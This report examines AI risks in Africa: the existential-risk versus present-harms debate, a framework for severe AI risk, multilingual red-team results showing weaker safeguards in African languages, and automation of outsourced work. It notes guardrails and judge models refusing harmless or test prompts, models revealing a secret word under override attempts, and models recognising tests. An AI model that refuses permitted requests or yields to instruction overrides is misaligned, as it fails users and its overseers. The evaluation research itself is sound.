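A company that warns its product could end the world also tells investors how powerful the product is. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* compares existential-risk warnings to "glorified press releases". OpenAI may also find it more comfortable to talk vaguely about future dangers than to answer questions about workers paid $1.32 an hour.

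But many of the people warning about catastrophe don't sell AI. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 AI professors signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk a global priority. These warnings have also led to laws that bind AI companies, although California's law mostly requires disclosure.

Meta does not fit this claim well. It is a defendant in all of these Kenyan lawsuits, yet Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens humanity. Companies can neglect workers in Nairobi whatever they believe about extinction, and a warning about extinction can be true even if someone profits from it.

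### Is the danger still speculative?

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", arguing that such a system would face many physical limits and that researchers would have several checkpoints at which to intervene.

Since early 2025, AI agents have gone from completing ten-minute coding jobs to completing full days of work. Several companies couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Models also now recognise more often when they are being tested. Research ICT Africa reports that Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a Ghanaian company, got an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances.

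This makes "speculative" a poor description of dangerous capabilities, though it is still a fair one for extinction, because nobody has observed the later steps that would lead there, such as an AI system resisting every attempt to stop it. Biological misuse is somewhere in between, since an attacker would still need materials and skill. Faster progress also weakens the argument about checkpoints, which only help if people have time to notice a problem and act on it.

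### Whose future?

Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, argues that some existential-risk arguments amount to telling everyone to wait until the most privileged are in danger (quoted in Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*).

The thresholds in frontier law give this claim some support. The damage threshold in California's law is $1 billion. The Gambia's economy produces roughly $2.5 billion a year, so $900 million of damage there would equal more than a third of national income and still fall short. (The law also counts deaths and serious injuries, so a disaster could qualify that way.)

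However, extinction would kill people in Banjul as well as in San Francisco. Whittaker's point is a stronger objection to people who decide for everyone what a good future looks like than to people who want to prevent extinction.

### Ubuntu

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi gives the present-harms critique a philosophical basis in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He draws on *ubuntu*, an ethic from southern Africa that bases personhood on relationships with others. People often sum it up with the Zulu proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons".

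Mhlambi argues that much Western thought ties personhood to an individual's ability to reason, and that AI's builders inherited this idea. Under ubuntu, people become persons through how they treat one another, so a technology can harm them by damaging their relationships. On this view, an automated decision that excludes someone from a community is wrong even if it is statistically accurate.

In Motaung's case in Nairobi, Meta's lawyers told the court that the company "was not and has never been his employer". Contract law starts with who signed the agreement, but under Ubuntu Meta would have duties to Motaung whoever paid his wages, because it depended on his work and controlled much of his working day.

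One objection to invoking ubuntu is that a single philosophy can't represent a whole continent. The word comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and Hausa or Egyptian people may have no attachment to it. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013) that even in South Africa it had become an elite project out of step with how people live. An ethic of community can also be used to justify pressuring dissidents to conform.

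The objection shows that it's wrong to call ubuntu "the African view" of AI, but it doesn't refute Mhlambi's argument. Readers can judge that argument on its merits, just as they can judge Kant's without asking whether he speaks for Europe.

Ubuntu doesn't clearly favour present harms over existential risk either. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose includes the dead and people not yet born in the community. In his version of Ubuntu, letting humanity die out would betray a great many relationships.

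### Do both kinds of harm share causes and remedies?

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's AI can make other existential risks worse. Facebook posts that inflame a war, for example, could weaken governments that would later have to cooperate against a pandemic. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely any such chain of events is.

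Some remedies would help with both present harms and existential risk. After Motaung sued, lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him speaking to the press. An engineer who discovers that a laboratory has hidden a dangerous test result would need much the same protection from being silenced. Independent inspectors and courts with jurisdiction over foreign companies would also help with both. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that AGI gets too much attention when today's models already need governing.

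Present harms and existential risk sometimes need different measures, such as counselling for moderators with post-traumatic stress and screening DNA orders to prevent a biological attack. Kenya's labour ministry should probably help the moderators first, however likely extinction is, because it knows who the victims are and has power over employers in Nairobi. A diplomat negotiating rules for frontier models has different powers, so the same ranking doesn't automatically apply to her.

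Work to reduce one kind of harm sometimes causes the other. OpenAI's filter made ChatGPT safer for its users, but Kenyan workers read descriptions of torture to build it. A government that demands better filters could also ask who will label the examples, how much they will earn and whether they will get counselling.

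## Which severe AI risks could reach Africa, and would existing tests find them?

Liz Orembo distinguishes what a model can do from how people use it, but a disaster could depend on both. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) examines which disasters frontier AI could cause in African countries and whether developers' tests would detect those risks. The paper offers definitions and methods, but the researchers tested no models.

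### What counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a frontier system will kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its GDP. They say that hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks should also count, but they omit this from their final recommended definition.

They chose the casualty figures based on recent violence in Africa. Attackers in Axum, Ethiopia, killed hundreds of civilians in about a day in November 2020, and Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Both are large enough to qualify, but Burundi's 2015 crisis probably isn't, because it killed fewer people, an estimated 700 to 1,000, and did so too slowly, over as much as a year.

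Frontier AI caused none of these deaths. To count as a severe AI risk, a disaster must also meet two conditions. *Amplification* means the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. *Suddenness* means the harm comes too fast for ordinary institutions to cope. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths caused by an AI system over a decade as a social effect of AI that needs different methods.

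They set a high bar for amplification so that money and effort go where AI is the main source of danger. But on a strict reading, this excludes any case where the death toll would have reached the thousands without AI. Suppose AI-written incitement raises the toll of ethnic violence from 500 to 3,000. That case counts, but one where incitement raises the toll from 3,000 to 6,000 doesn't, even though AI has caused 3,000 extra deaths rather than 2,500. The rule therefore works worst in the countries that are already in the most danger. It would be better to count the extra deaths.

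### Five per cent of GDP or a billion dollars?

Anthropic and OpenAI put the economic threshold for catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues point out that a $200 billion loss would be about one and a half times Kenya's yearly output, and Kenya has only about $10 billion in foreign reserves. The same loss would be about 6 per cent of Britain's output, and Britain could borrow to cover much of it.

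American state laws set lower thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as Ireri and colleagues described it in February 2026, uses 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same dollar figure but 50 casualties.

| Economy | Yearly GDP | 5 per cent of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $0.82 billion | $0.04 billion | 122% |
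| Small economy (invented) | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Large economy (invented) | $400 billion | $20 billion | 0.25% |

São Tomé could lose a whole year's output without reaching the $1 billion in the state laws.

The two thresholds are equal for an economy of $20 billion, and the 5 per cent rule is more lenient for any larger economy. Under that rule, the $400 billion economy could lose $15 billion, fifteen times California's figure, without the loss counting as a severe event. The casualty threshold Ireri and colleagues propose is also more lenient, since 500 deaths spread over six months would exceed California's threshold but not theirs. An African regulator would do better to use whichever threshold is lower than to replace one with the other.

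### How a hazard becomes a disaster

Ireri and colleagues describe risk as a combination of *hazard* (a source of danger), *vulnerability* (a weakness that lets the hazard do harm) and *exposure* (how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard).

Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The organisation used much the same strategy of sustained spraying everywhere. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa. The disease was the same, but African health systems were weaker and malaria affected larger areas. Ireri and colleagues quote a history of the campaign, which concludes that "nobody knew how to deal with the problems of tropical Africa".

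They don't trace an AI disaster from start to finish, but their framework can be used to construct an example. Suppose a health ministry uses a frontier AI agent to read daily reports from 1,000 clinics and alert its two epidemiologists to possible outbreaks. The developer tested the agent in a country where clinics report every day, so a missing report nearly always meant that there was nothing to report. In the ministry's country, power cuts often stop clinics from reporting for days, but the agent still takes a missing report to mean that there is nothing to report.

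The hazard is the agent's mistake combined with a new infection. The vulnerability is unreliable electricity and too few staff to check the agent's work. The exposure is large because all 1,000 clinics depend on the same system.

Suppose also that cases double every five days, that deaths rise in proportion to the number of cases when the response begins, and that a prompt response would have limited the toll to 150. The delay then makes a big difference:

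| Delay caused by the agent | Number of doublings | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 |
| 10 days | 2 | 600 |
| 20 days | 4 | 2,400 |

With a delay of 20 days, the outbreak meets the main threshold and is sudden. It also meets the amplification condition if staff would otherwise have phoned the silent clinics. But a badly designed spreadsheet could produce the same error, so frontier AI is a necessary cause only if the ministry wouldn't have automated the job without a model that could read messy reports.

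### Four ways to build a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of how harm could happen and where someone could stop it. Ireri and colleagues recommend four ways to build one, and all four could be used for the outbreak agent.

*Reference class forecasting* starts with what happened in similar cases. Analysts could count how often past outbreaks in the region went unnoticed for three weeks, then adjust the figure for what is new about the biological agent. The method needs little more than desk research, so it suits organisations with small budgets. It works badly when records are poor or the technology has no close precedent.

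*Structured expert elicitation* turns expert judgement into probabilities. The organisers also ask questions with known answers, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Few people know both frontier AI and a particular country's health system, so Ireri and colleagues would divide the work. To take invented figures, AI specialists might put the chance that the agent misreads silence at 20 per cent, and local epidemiologists might put the chance that this leads to thousands of deaths at 5 per cent, which gives a combined risk of 1 per cent. The result can look more precise than it is, and it depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

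In *scenario planning*, officials imagine several futures and check whether their plans would work in each. The ministry might consider a week-long power cut, a radio rumour that clinics are spreading the disease, and a neighbour that closes its border. Ireri and colleagues recommend this method where few people are online, because officials can use it to trace harm that reaches people indirectly. The method doesn't show how likely each future is.

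*System-theoretic process analysis* treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts map the control loop connecting the clinics, the agent, the epidemiologists and the response teams, then look for actions that would be unsafe. They would ask what happens if the agent marks a district as clear when its clinics have sent no reports, and would find that nothing in the loop shows whether those clinics have no cases or no power. A simple fix is for the system to tell someone to phone a clinic after a day without reports.

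This last method fits the outbreak agent best, because each part of the system can work as designed while the whole fails. But it is demanding, because analysts must know the system well. Ireri and colleagues recommend it for countries with weak state institutions, where human supervision is often unreliable and systems need to fail safely without it. For countries at war, they suggest combining several methods to account for local grievances and armed groups.

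### Would developers' tests find the problem?

Ireri and colleagues argue that evaluations done in one place are often not valid in another. Testers may examine a model's answers but not the people and infrastructure around it, then assume that a good result in one country will hold in another.

Conditions differ. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to figures they cite. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. About 1 per cent of the world's health data comes from Africa. These are averages, and a private hospital in Cape Town may have more in common with one in London than with a rural clinic in Chad.

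Whether a test's results apply in Africa depends on what the test measures. According to Ireri and colleagues, the leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape control. If a test in London shows that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the finding is just as useful in Lagos. But the test doesn't show how quickly Lagos would detect an outbreak, and a model's safeguards may be weaker in some African languages.

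Ireri and colleagues similarly conclude that there is no separate African kind of misalignment, because developers everywhere use the same mathematics and much the same model designs. But unfamiliar conditions can reveal an existing fault, as the power cuts do with the outbreak agent.

The companies' tests could therefore catch some of the worst dangers to Africans, but they would probably miss the problem of the silent clinics, because it involves no weapon or rogue system and the agent might score very well on medical questions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) recommends testing the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone. For the outbreak agent, this would mean giving it realistic reports, withholding those from some clinics, and checking whether an overworked epidemiologist notices.

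A ministry could probably afford such a test. Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, lets researchers build their own evaluations. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million. At that price 50 million tokens cost $500, so they may have meant $6,000 a year. Buying used hardware to run the largest open models would cost much more, by their estimate $40,000 to $300,000 or more. They suggest using cheap models for most of the work and keeping expensive ones for difficult cases. Realistic local data may be harder to get than money, and collecting it can take so long that the ministry starts using the system before the data is ready.

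### A wider map of African risks

AI4D's 2025 agenda for AI safety, by Samuel Segun and co-authors, covers many more harms. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, following that year's International AI Safety Report. The last column of the table below applies the thresholds and conditions that Ireri and colleagues propose.

| Category | Harms on the map | Could they be severe? |
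|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, manipulated opinion, foreign influence, military misuse, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls | Yes, if AI-written incitement causes a massacre or an attack shuts down essential services |
| Malfunction | Unreliable medical and teaching tools, biased decisions | Yes, if many clinics depend on one faulty system |
| Systemic risk | Lost jobs, carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste | Rarely, because most of the harm builds up slowly |

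The map leaves out some catastrophic risks. None of its ten headings covers biological weapons. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about drones, mercenaries and extremist groups rather than AI systems that resist their operators.

Segun and co-authors use a very broad definition of AI safety, which covers ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as technical and existential ones. It includes both mobile money scams in Ghana and discarded electronics at an Accra dump. These are real problems, but the people who understand electronic waste mostly work in environment ministries. A safety institute responsible for all these harms would struggle to decide what to test first, and a government could claim to be working on AI safety without considering a severe risk. Ireri and colleagues' narrower definition makes that choice easier, although other institutions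 would have to deal with slow harms.

### Are the risks greater in Africa?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the Global South is "disproportionately exposed" to AI risks. It attributes this to reliance on foreign software, limited ability to withstand and reduce harm, and data gaps that make systems work less well locally. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, also expect the effects of advanced AI to be more severe there.

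This is plausible, but none of these works measures it. The UN panel makes a similar claim about misuse of AI but cites a dataset of stereotypes in different languages, which can't show how well a country would withstand an attack. The panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't assess some of the dangers that matter most to countries at war.

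The agreement between these works is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some authors. Cecil Abungu co-wrote the AI4D agenda, the paper with Ireri and the one with Wiaterek. Tegawendé Bissyandé worked on the AI4D agenda and sits on the UN panel.

The evidence that governments are unprepared is better. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which AI4D cites, assessed 41 African countries and found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. The index counts work by civil society and companies as well as by governments, so it found no such work by any of the three in the other 30 countries.

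### No such disaster has happened yet

Nobody has recorded an event, in Africa or elsewhere, that meets Ireri and colleagues' definition. A rough calculation shows how reassuring this should be. If 54 African countries have each been exposed to frontier AI for three years, they have gone 162 country-years without such an event. The chance of this would be about 20 per cent if each country's yearly risk were 1 in 100, and about 85 per cent if it were 1 in 1,000.

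The record therefore favours the lower figure by about four to one, but is compatible with both. It is a weaker guide to the future, because the calculation assumes that the danger stays constant and each country's risk is independent. AI agents have become much more capable since early 2025, and ministries are only beginning to depend on them. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

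Weak digitisation also protects people from some risks. A faulty AI agent can't mislead a clinic that keeps paper records and phones the district office, and an attack on online banking does less damage where most people use cash. Ireri and colleagues reply that AI can harm people who are offline. Incitement written by a chatbot can spread by radio, text message or word of mouth, and foreign organisations may use AI to make decisions about people who have never used it. An engineered disease would spread without an internet connection. Their reply is convincing for disease and incitement, but much less convincing for failures of automated services.

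Keeping clinics offline for safety would also do harm. According to the UN panel, studies in Kenya found that patients did better when clinicians had AI support. Because doctors and nurses are so scarce, a ministry that refuses a useful tool to avoid a rare disaster may lose more lives than it saves. The ministry would usually do better to adopt the tool, keep the phone line to the district office, and test what happens when the power goes out.

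## Are frontier models less safe in African languages?

Frontier models are mostly less safe in African languages, but this depends a great deal on the model. In the best recent test, one of OpenAI's models handled dangerous requests almost as well in ten African languages as in English. Small models that anyone can download did far worse. Bad medical translation is a separate danger that better refusals won't fix.

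### Why safety might not carry over

After a model has learned to write, developers teach it what to refuse by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Most of those examples are in English and a few other widely used languages. Developers hope the model will learn general rules, such as not helping with fraud, and apply them in Hausa too, but it may partly learn to react to wording typical of harmful requests in English. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, gives this as one plausible explanation of its results.

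Tests in 2023 found that the leading models of the time refused harmful requests less often in languages such as Zulu than in English. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have had the same problem.

Checking the answers is also harder. A test produces thousands of them, so researchers usually use another model as a judge, and the judge has safeguards of its own. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on harmful prompts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to give a verdict 5 per cent of the time in English and 36 per cent in African languages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 63 and 71 per cent of the time, and they stopped using it. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it almost always gave a verdict. Human reviewers are the alternative, but they are scarce and the material is unpleasant. Azime and colleagues recruited three native speakers and a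 coordinator for each language.

### Three ways to fail

A general-purpose chatbot used in Hausa could help a fraudster write a convincing scam, which is the kind of failure most safety tests are designed to catch. It could also refuse to tell an honest person how to register a charity, or misread a question about medicine and give an answer that puts the patient in hospital.

These failures need separate scores, because a model that refused every request would score well on safety without being useful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, used Gemini to rate answers separately for safety, helpfulness and language quality.

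There is less evidence on needless refusals than on the other two failures. Azime and colleagues found that chatbots seldom refused harmless requests in any of the languages they tested. Guardrail models, the small filters that some companies run alongside a chatbot to block dangerous prompts, performed worse. Several wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in African languages, while Llama Guard and WildGuard instead let harmful ones through.

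### Kiswahili in the governments' joint test

Government bodies from Kenya and eight other members of an international testing network have run the main official test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, of which only Kiswahili (Swahili) is African. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts, up to about 700 in each language, on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model judged the answers, but people checked its verdicts and made the final decisions.

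An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. Across all the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent. Both stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results in every language.

Some individual results were bad despite the reassuring averages. In Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to override its instructions. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points within the same category of harm. A Kenyan ministry's choice of model could therefore matter more than the language its citizens use.

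The Kenyan reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. One answer gave some of the steps for doing something illegal before noting that it was illegal. In another, a model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some answers were in English, and others repeated the question or answered a different one. The judge model also made mistakes, such as missing a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

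Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they ran most tests only once and had few reviewers. The models were also modest even for early 2025, when they were tested. Kiswahili is an easy case by African standards. One collection of web text that Azime and colleagues cite has 2,400 megabytes of Kiswahili and only five of Wolof.

### The tests of 2026

Two other studies found much wider gaps than the joint exercise did. According to *LSR*, a model that is 90 per cent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 per cent of harmful requests in West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Elsewhere the paper puts the failure rate at 35 to 55 per cent, so the figure is probably best given as about half. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three old models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101,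 refused no harmful prompts in Yoruba, although they refused many in English. The refusal rate of GPT-4o Mini, also an old model, fell by 46 percentage points.

AfriGuard includes newer models. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. Grok 3, a model from xAI, generated scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then generated two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. For example, one scenario is about fake charities in eastern Congo, and one of its harmless prompts is a question about how to register an organisation legally. Google's software translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations.

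GPT-5.6 Sol then scored a sample of 2,500 examples per model. These are some of the scores for handling safety and risk, out of 100:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
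| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |

The judge graded how well a model handled each request and also counted needless refusals as failures, so the scores are not percentages of safe answers.

The gap seems to have narrowed a lot in the best closed models, though the tests are too different to say by how much. It hasn't narrowed much in small models. The recent Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B do only a little better in African languages than Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little data. That is true for most of the table, though barely for the top row. A small African company can most easily afford to run the models near the bottom.

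A model can recognise harmful requests and still handle them badly. When Azime and colleagues asked AfriqueQwen to label prompts as safe or unsafe, it scored about 91 out of 100, the best of any open model. Yet it handled many of the same kinds of request badly.

The top score may be biased because GPT-5.6 Sol was judging a model from its own family, which Vij and colleagues had avoided for this reason. Human reviewers agreed with 87 to 96 per cent of Sol's labels, but they checked only Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. A two-point gap also matters more when scores are close to perfect. GPT-5.6 Luna fell 1.2 points short of a perfect score in English and 3.3 points short in African languages, nearly three times as far.

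AfriGuard is also mostly about ordinary crime and abuse. Its closest category to catastrophic risk, "systemic risks", includes sabotaging infrastructure and misusing AI on a large scale. No model scored above 33 out of 100 at identifying that category in African languages. A model can refuse a request without classifying it correctly, so these scores don't prove that the models would help a saboteur. But a good score on scams doesn't show that a model's safeguards against biological weapons work in Igbo.

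Developers' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. Orembo writes that frontier safety evaluations seldom include African languages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers some of them in a general-knowledge test, but a model could answer history questions correctly in Yoruba and still answer questions it should refuse.

### Safe because it didn't understand

A model can also fail to help a criminal because its answer is nonsense. Azime and colleagues found many such answers in African languages and call them "incidental non-assistance". Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 out of 100 for the quality of its answers in English and 8 in African languages.

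This makes refusal rates hard to interpret. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that, across models, harmful help fell as refusals rose in English, with a correlation of −0.84. In Yoruba the correlation was only −0.41, because a model that never refuses may still fail to say anything useful. The paper recommends publishing any figure for refusals or harm together with how often the model understood the prompt.

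Safety of this kind will disappear as models improve. If a language project gives a model much more Yoruba text but no examples of what to refuse, the model could become more useful to fraudsters as well as farmers. Local-language work and frontier safety are therefore the same task in this area, and people on both sides of the debate over priorities have a reason to fund it.

AfriGuard provides some direct evidence that one dataset can serve both purposes. The researchers used a single chip to train a small AfriqueQwen model on about 46,000 requests with suitable answers. Its safety score in African languages rose from 51 to 74 and its language quality score rose from 39 to 55, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58 to 48. When they instead trained the model to label each request before answering, its safety score dropped to 39, so someone has to test the result each time.

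### Mistranslations that could kill

The UN panel's most quoted examples are from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and a patient's intravenous antibiotics as "insecticides". The panel takes these examples from a single earlier source and doesn't name the translation system or say when it made the errors. The examples show that machine translation has made such errors in Tigrinya, but not that a current frontier model would.

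The evidence for Somali is better. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators graded 148 sections of hospital discharge instructions without knowing whether a person or the AI had translated them. They found errors that could affect a patient's care in 92 per cent of the AI's Somali sections, against 13 per cent of the human translators'. In Spanish the figure was 7 per cent for both, so a hospital that tested the AI only in Spanish would not have discovered the problem with its Somali translations.

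Errors can also mislead the doctor. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples of Gemini translating from Nigerian Fulfulde into English. Gemini turned a question about shortness of breath into "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" and a sentence about ways of measuring mortality into "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." It was still far better than the worst systems in the study, and it often simplified medical terms without getting them wrong.

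A refusal test would catch none of this, because nobody asked for anything harmful. Good results in English are also weak evidence that a model is safe in other languages. The UN panel reports that patients in Kenyan studies did better when clinicians had AI support, but that those studies used English. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted and tested it for that language.

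### Which languages are missing?

The refusal tests described here cover about fourteen of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. *TukaBench* (2026) adds Chichewa and Xhosa to those in AfriGuard, and the Yoruba study adds Nigerian Pidgin. None covers Somali or Tigrinya, where translation errors are serious. None covers Kinyarwanda either, although health workers in Rwanda already use an AI tool that translates to and from it.

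*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun et al.) calls for benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. If each language needed as many people as in AfriGuard, the benchmarks would require about 75 reviewers and 25 coordinators. A continental body could manage this more easily than a single health ministry, which supports Orembo's case for a regional safety institute under the African Union.

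### Isn't this the developers' job?

An African finance minister might object to paying to find faults in American products when Google and OpenAI have far more money, earn the revenue and are the only ones who can retrain their closed models. She would be largely right. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that safety training can degrade in languages with little data, so the companies can't claim they didn't know.

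That argument is less convincing for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The company or ministry that deploys such a model has to test it and perhaps train it further. Developers also need speakers of African languages to do the work properly, even when the money comes from elsewhere, as it did when Google's charitable arm helped fund AfriGuard.

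Governments can use procurement to make suppliers do much of this. Before a health ministry buys a chatbot, it could ask for test results in every language its patients will use, with separate figures for harmful answers, needless refusals and irrelevant answers. It could also require that native speakers check a sample, and that the service pass patients to a person when they write in a language in which the chatbot hasn't been tested.

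Vij and colleagues suggest that developers test especially in the languages their models officially support. But one of the two models in their exercise officially supported only English and still answered in other languages. A rule about supported languages would let a company avoid testing by officially supporting fewer of them, so it would be better to base the requirement on the languages that the buyer's patients speak.

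A government that pays for its own test should also keep some of the questions secret. The UN panel warns that models can memorise published answers, and AfriGuard is already online.

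## Could advanced AI close off growth through outsourced services?

Britain, South Korea and China all grew richer by moving farm workers into factories. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), the economist Dani Rodrik argued that this has become harder for countries that start late. Manufacturing's share of jobs peaked in Western Europe when incomes were around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many sub-Saharan countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700. Modern factories need fewer workers, and latecomers have to compete with established exporters from the start.

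Several African governments therefore hope to grow their economies by selling office work abroad, from call centres and bookkeeping to software, much of which is known as *business process outsourcing*. India is the model. *Preparing for AI in the BPO and ITES Sector in Africa* (Scott, Natabaalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Indian industry earned nearly $200 billion in 2021, about 8 per cent of GDP, and employed some five million people. Africa's industry employs 1.1 million and has 2 per cent of the world market. Young people can get these jobs without much experience, and in some places entry-level pay is ten times the minimum wage.

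### Egypt, South Africa and Kenya

| Country | Jobs | Yearly earnings | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Over 195,000, at multinationals | $5.2 billion in exports | $6 billion in exports in 2026 |
| South Africa | About 200,000 created since 2006 | $422 million, probably from new jobs only | 500,000 jobs by 2030 |
| Kenya | Over 36,000 | $400 million in revenue | One million digital jobs |

Egypt earns the most. Its figures, including $5.2 billion in offshoring exports, come from ITIDA's *Egypt’s Offshoring Exports Reach $5.2B* (2026), a press release by the government agency that promotes the industry. Its target of $6 billion in 2026 comes from Arab Finance's *Egypt expands digital talent programs as offshoring exports target $6B in 2026* (2026).

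South Africa's much smaller earnings figure probably measures something different. Mzekandaba (2026), in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*, reports $422 million in export revenue and 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in 2025, or about $16,000 per new job. Figures from the industry association, BPESA, for April to June 2025 also work out to about $16,000 per new job, so the association seems to count only what the new jobs earn.

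Kenya's outsourcing industry is much smaller than the country hopes to make it. The table's job and revenue figures come from the country's investment authority, as reported by Kenya News Agency. In a speech published by the Office of the President of Kenya, the president promised more than a million digital jobs by 2026, a broader category than outsourcing. In February 2026, four operators formed an alliance to reach 100,000 digital jobs by the end of the year, according to *Kenya Launches Outsourcing Alliance to Target 100,000 Digital Jobs* (Lokossou, 2026).

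Even if all goes well, outsourcing can employ only a small part of Africa's young workforce. Scott and colleagues cite a projection of 1.8 million more direct jobs across the continent by 2030, or roughly 300,000 a year. That is enough for about one in every 35 to 40 young Africans who start looking for work each year. But the industry also earns foreign currency, and its workers spend their wages locally.

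### How much of the work could AI do?

Scott and colleagues made the most detailed estimate for Africa, in a project by the research firms Caribou Digital and Genesis Analytics. They used job advertisements and consultations to list 130 tasks in 36 kinds of job. They rated each task by how much of it AI could take over within five years: 90 per cent or more, around half, or little to none. They weighted the ratings by the number of people in each job and asked industry experts to check them.

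Just over 40 per cent of the work came out as highly automatable. The share depends far more on seniority than on the type of work:

| Type of work | Share of industry's jobs | Junior | Intermediate | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 44% | 52% | 23% | 5% |
| IT services | 25% | 54% | 30% | 6% |
| Finance and accounting | 13% | 60% | 34% | 0% |
| Data work for AI | 3% | 39% | 8% | 0% |

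This is bad news for an industry in which 68 per cent of jobs are junior. It's worse for women, who hold 52 per cent of the junior jobs but only 36 per cent of the senior ones. Scott and colleagues calculate that women's work is on average 10 per cent more susceptible to automation than men's. UN News (2025) also reports a gap worldwide, with 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's in the highest-risk category, largely because so many women do clerical work.

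These ratings are informed guesses based on AI as it was at the time. Scott and colleagues wrote that a single system could not yet move between fields such as recognising images and generating language, but current models do both. Updated ratings would almost certainly show more of the work to be at risk, including some of the senior work.

### Why exposed tasks are not lost jobs

Scott and colleagues interviewed Norah, who answers customers' questions by live chat in Uganda. Her employer introduced an AI assistant that suggests four replies to each message, and she picks the best. The company then raised her target from 20 enquiries a shift to 30. At that rate, it would have needed a third fewer agents if the number of enquiries had stayed the same, but just as many if enquiries had grown by half.

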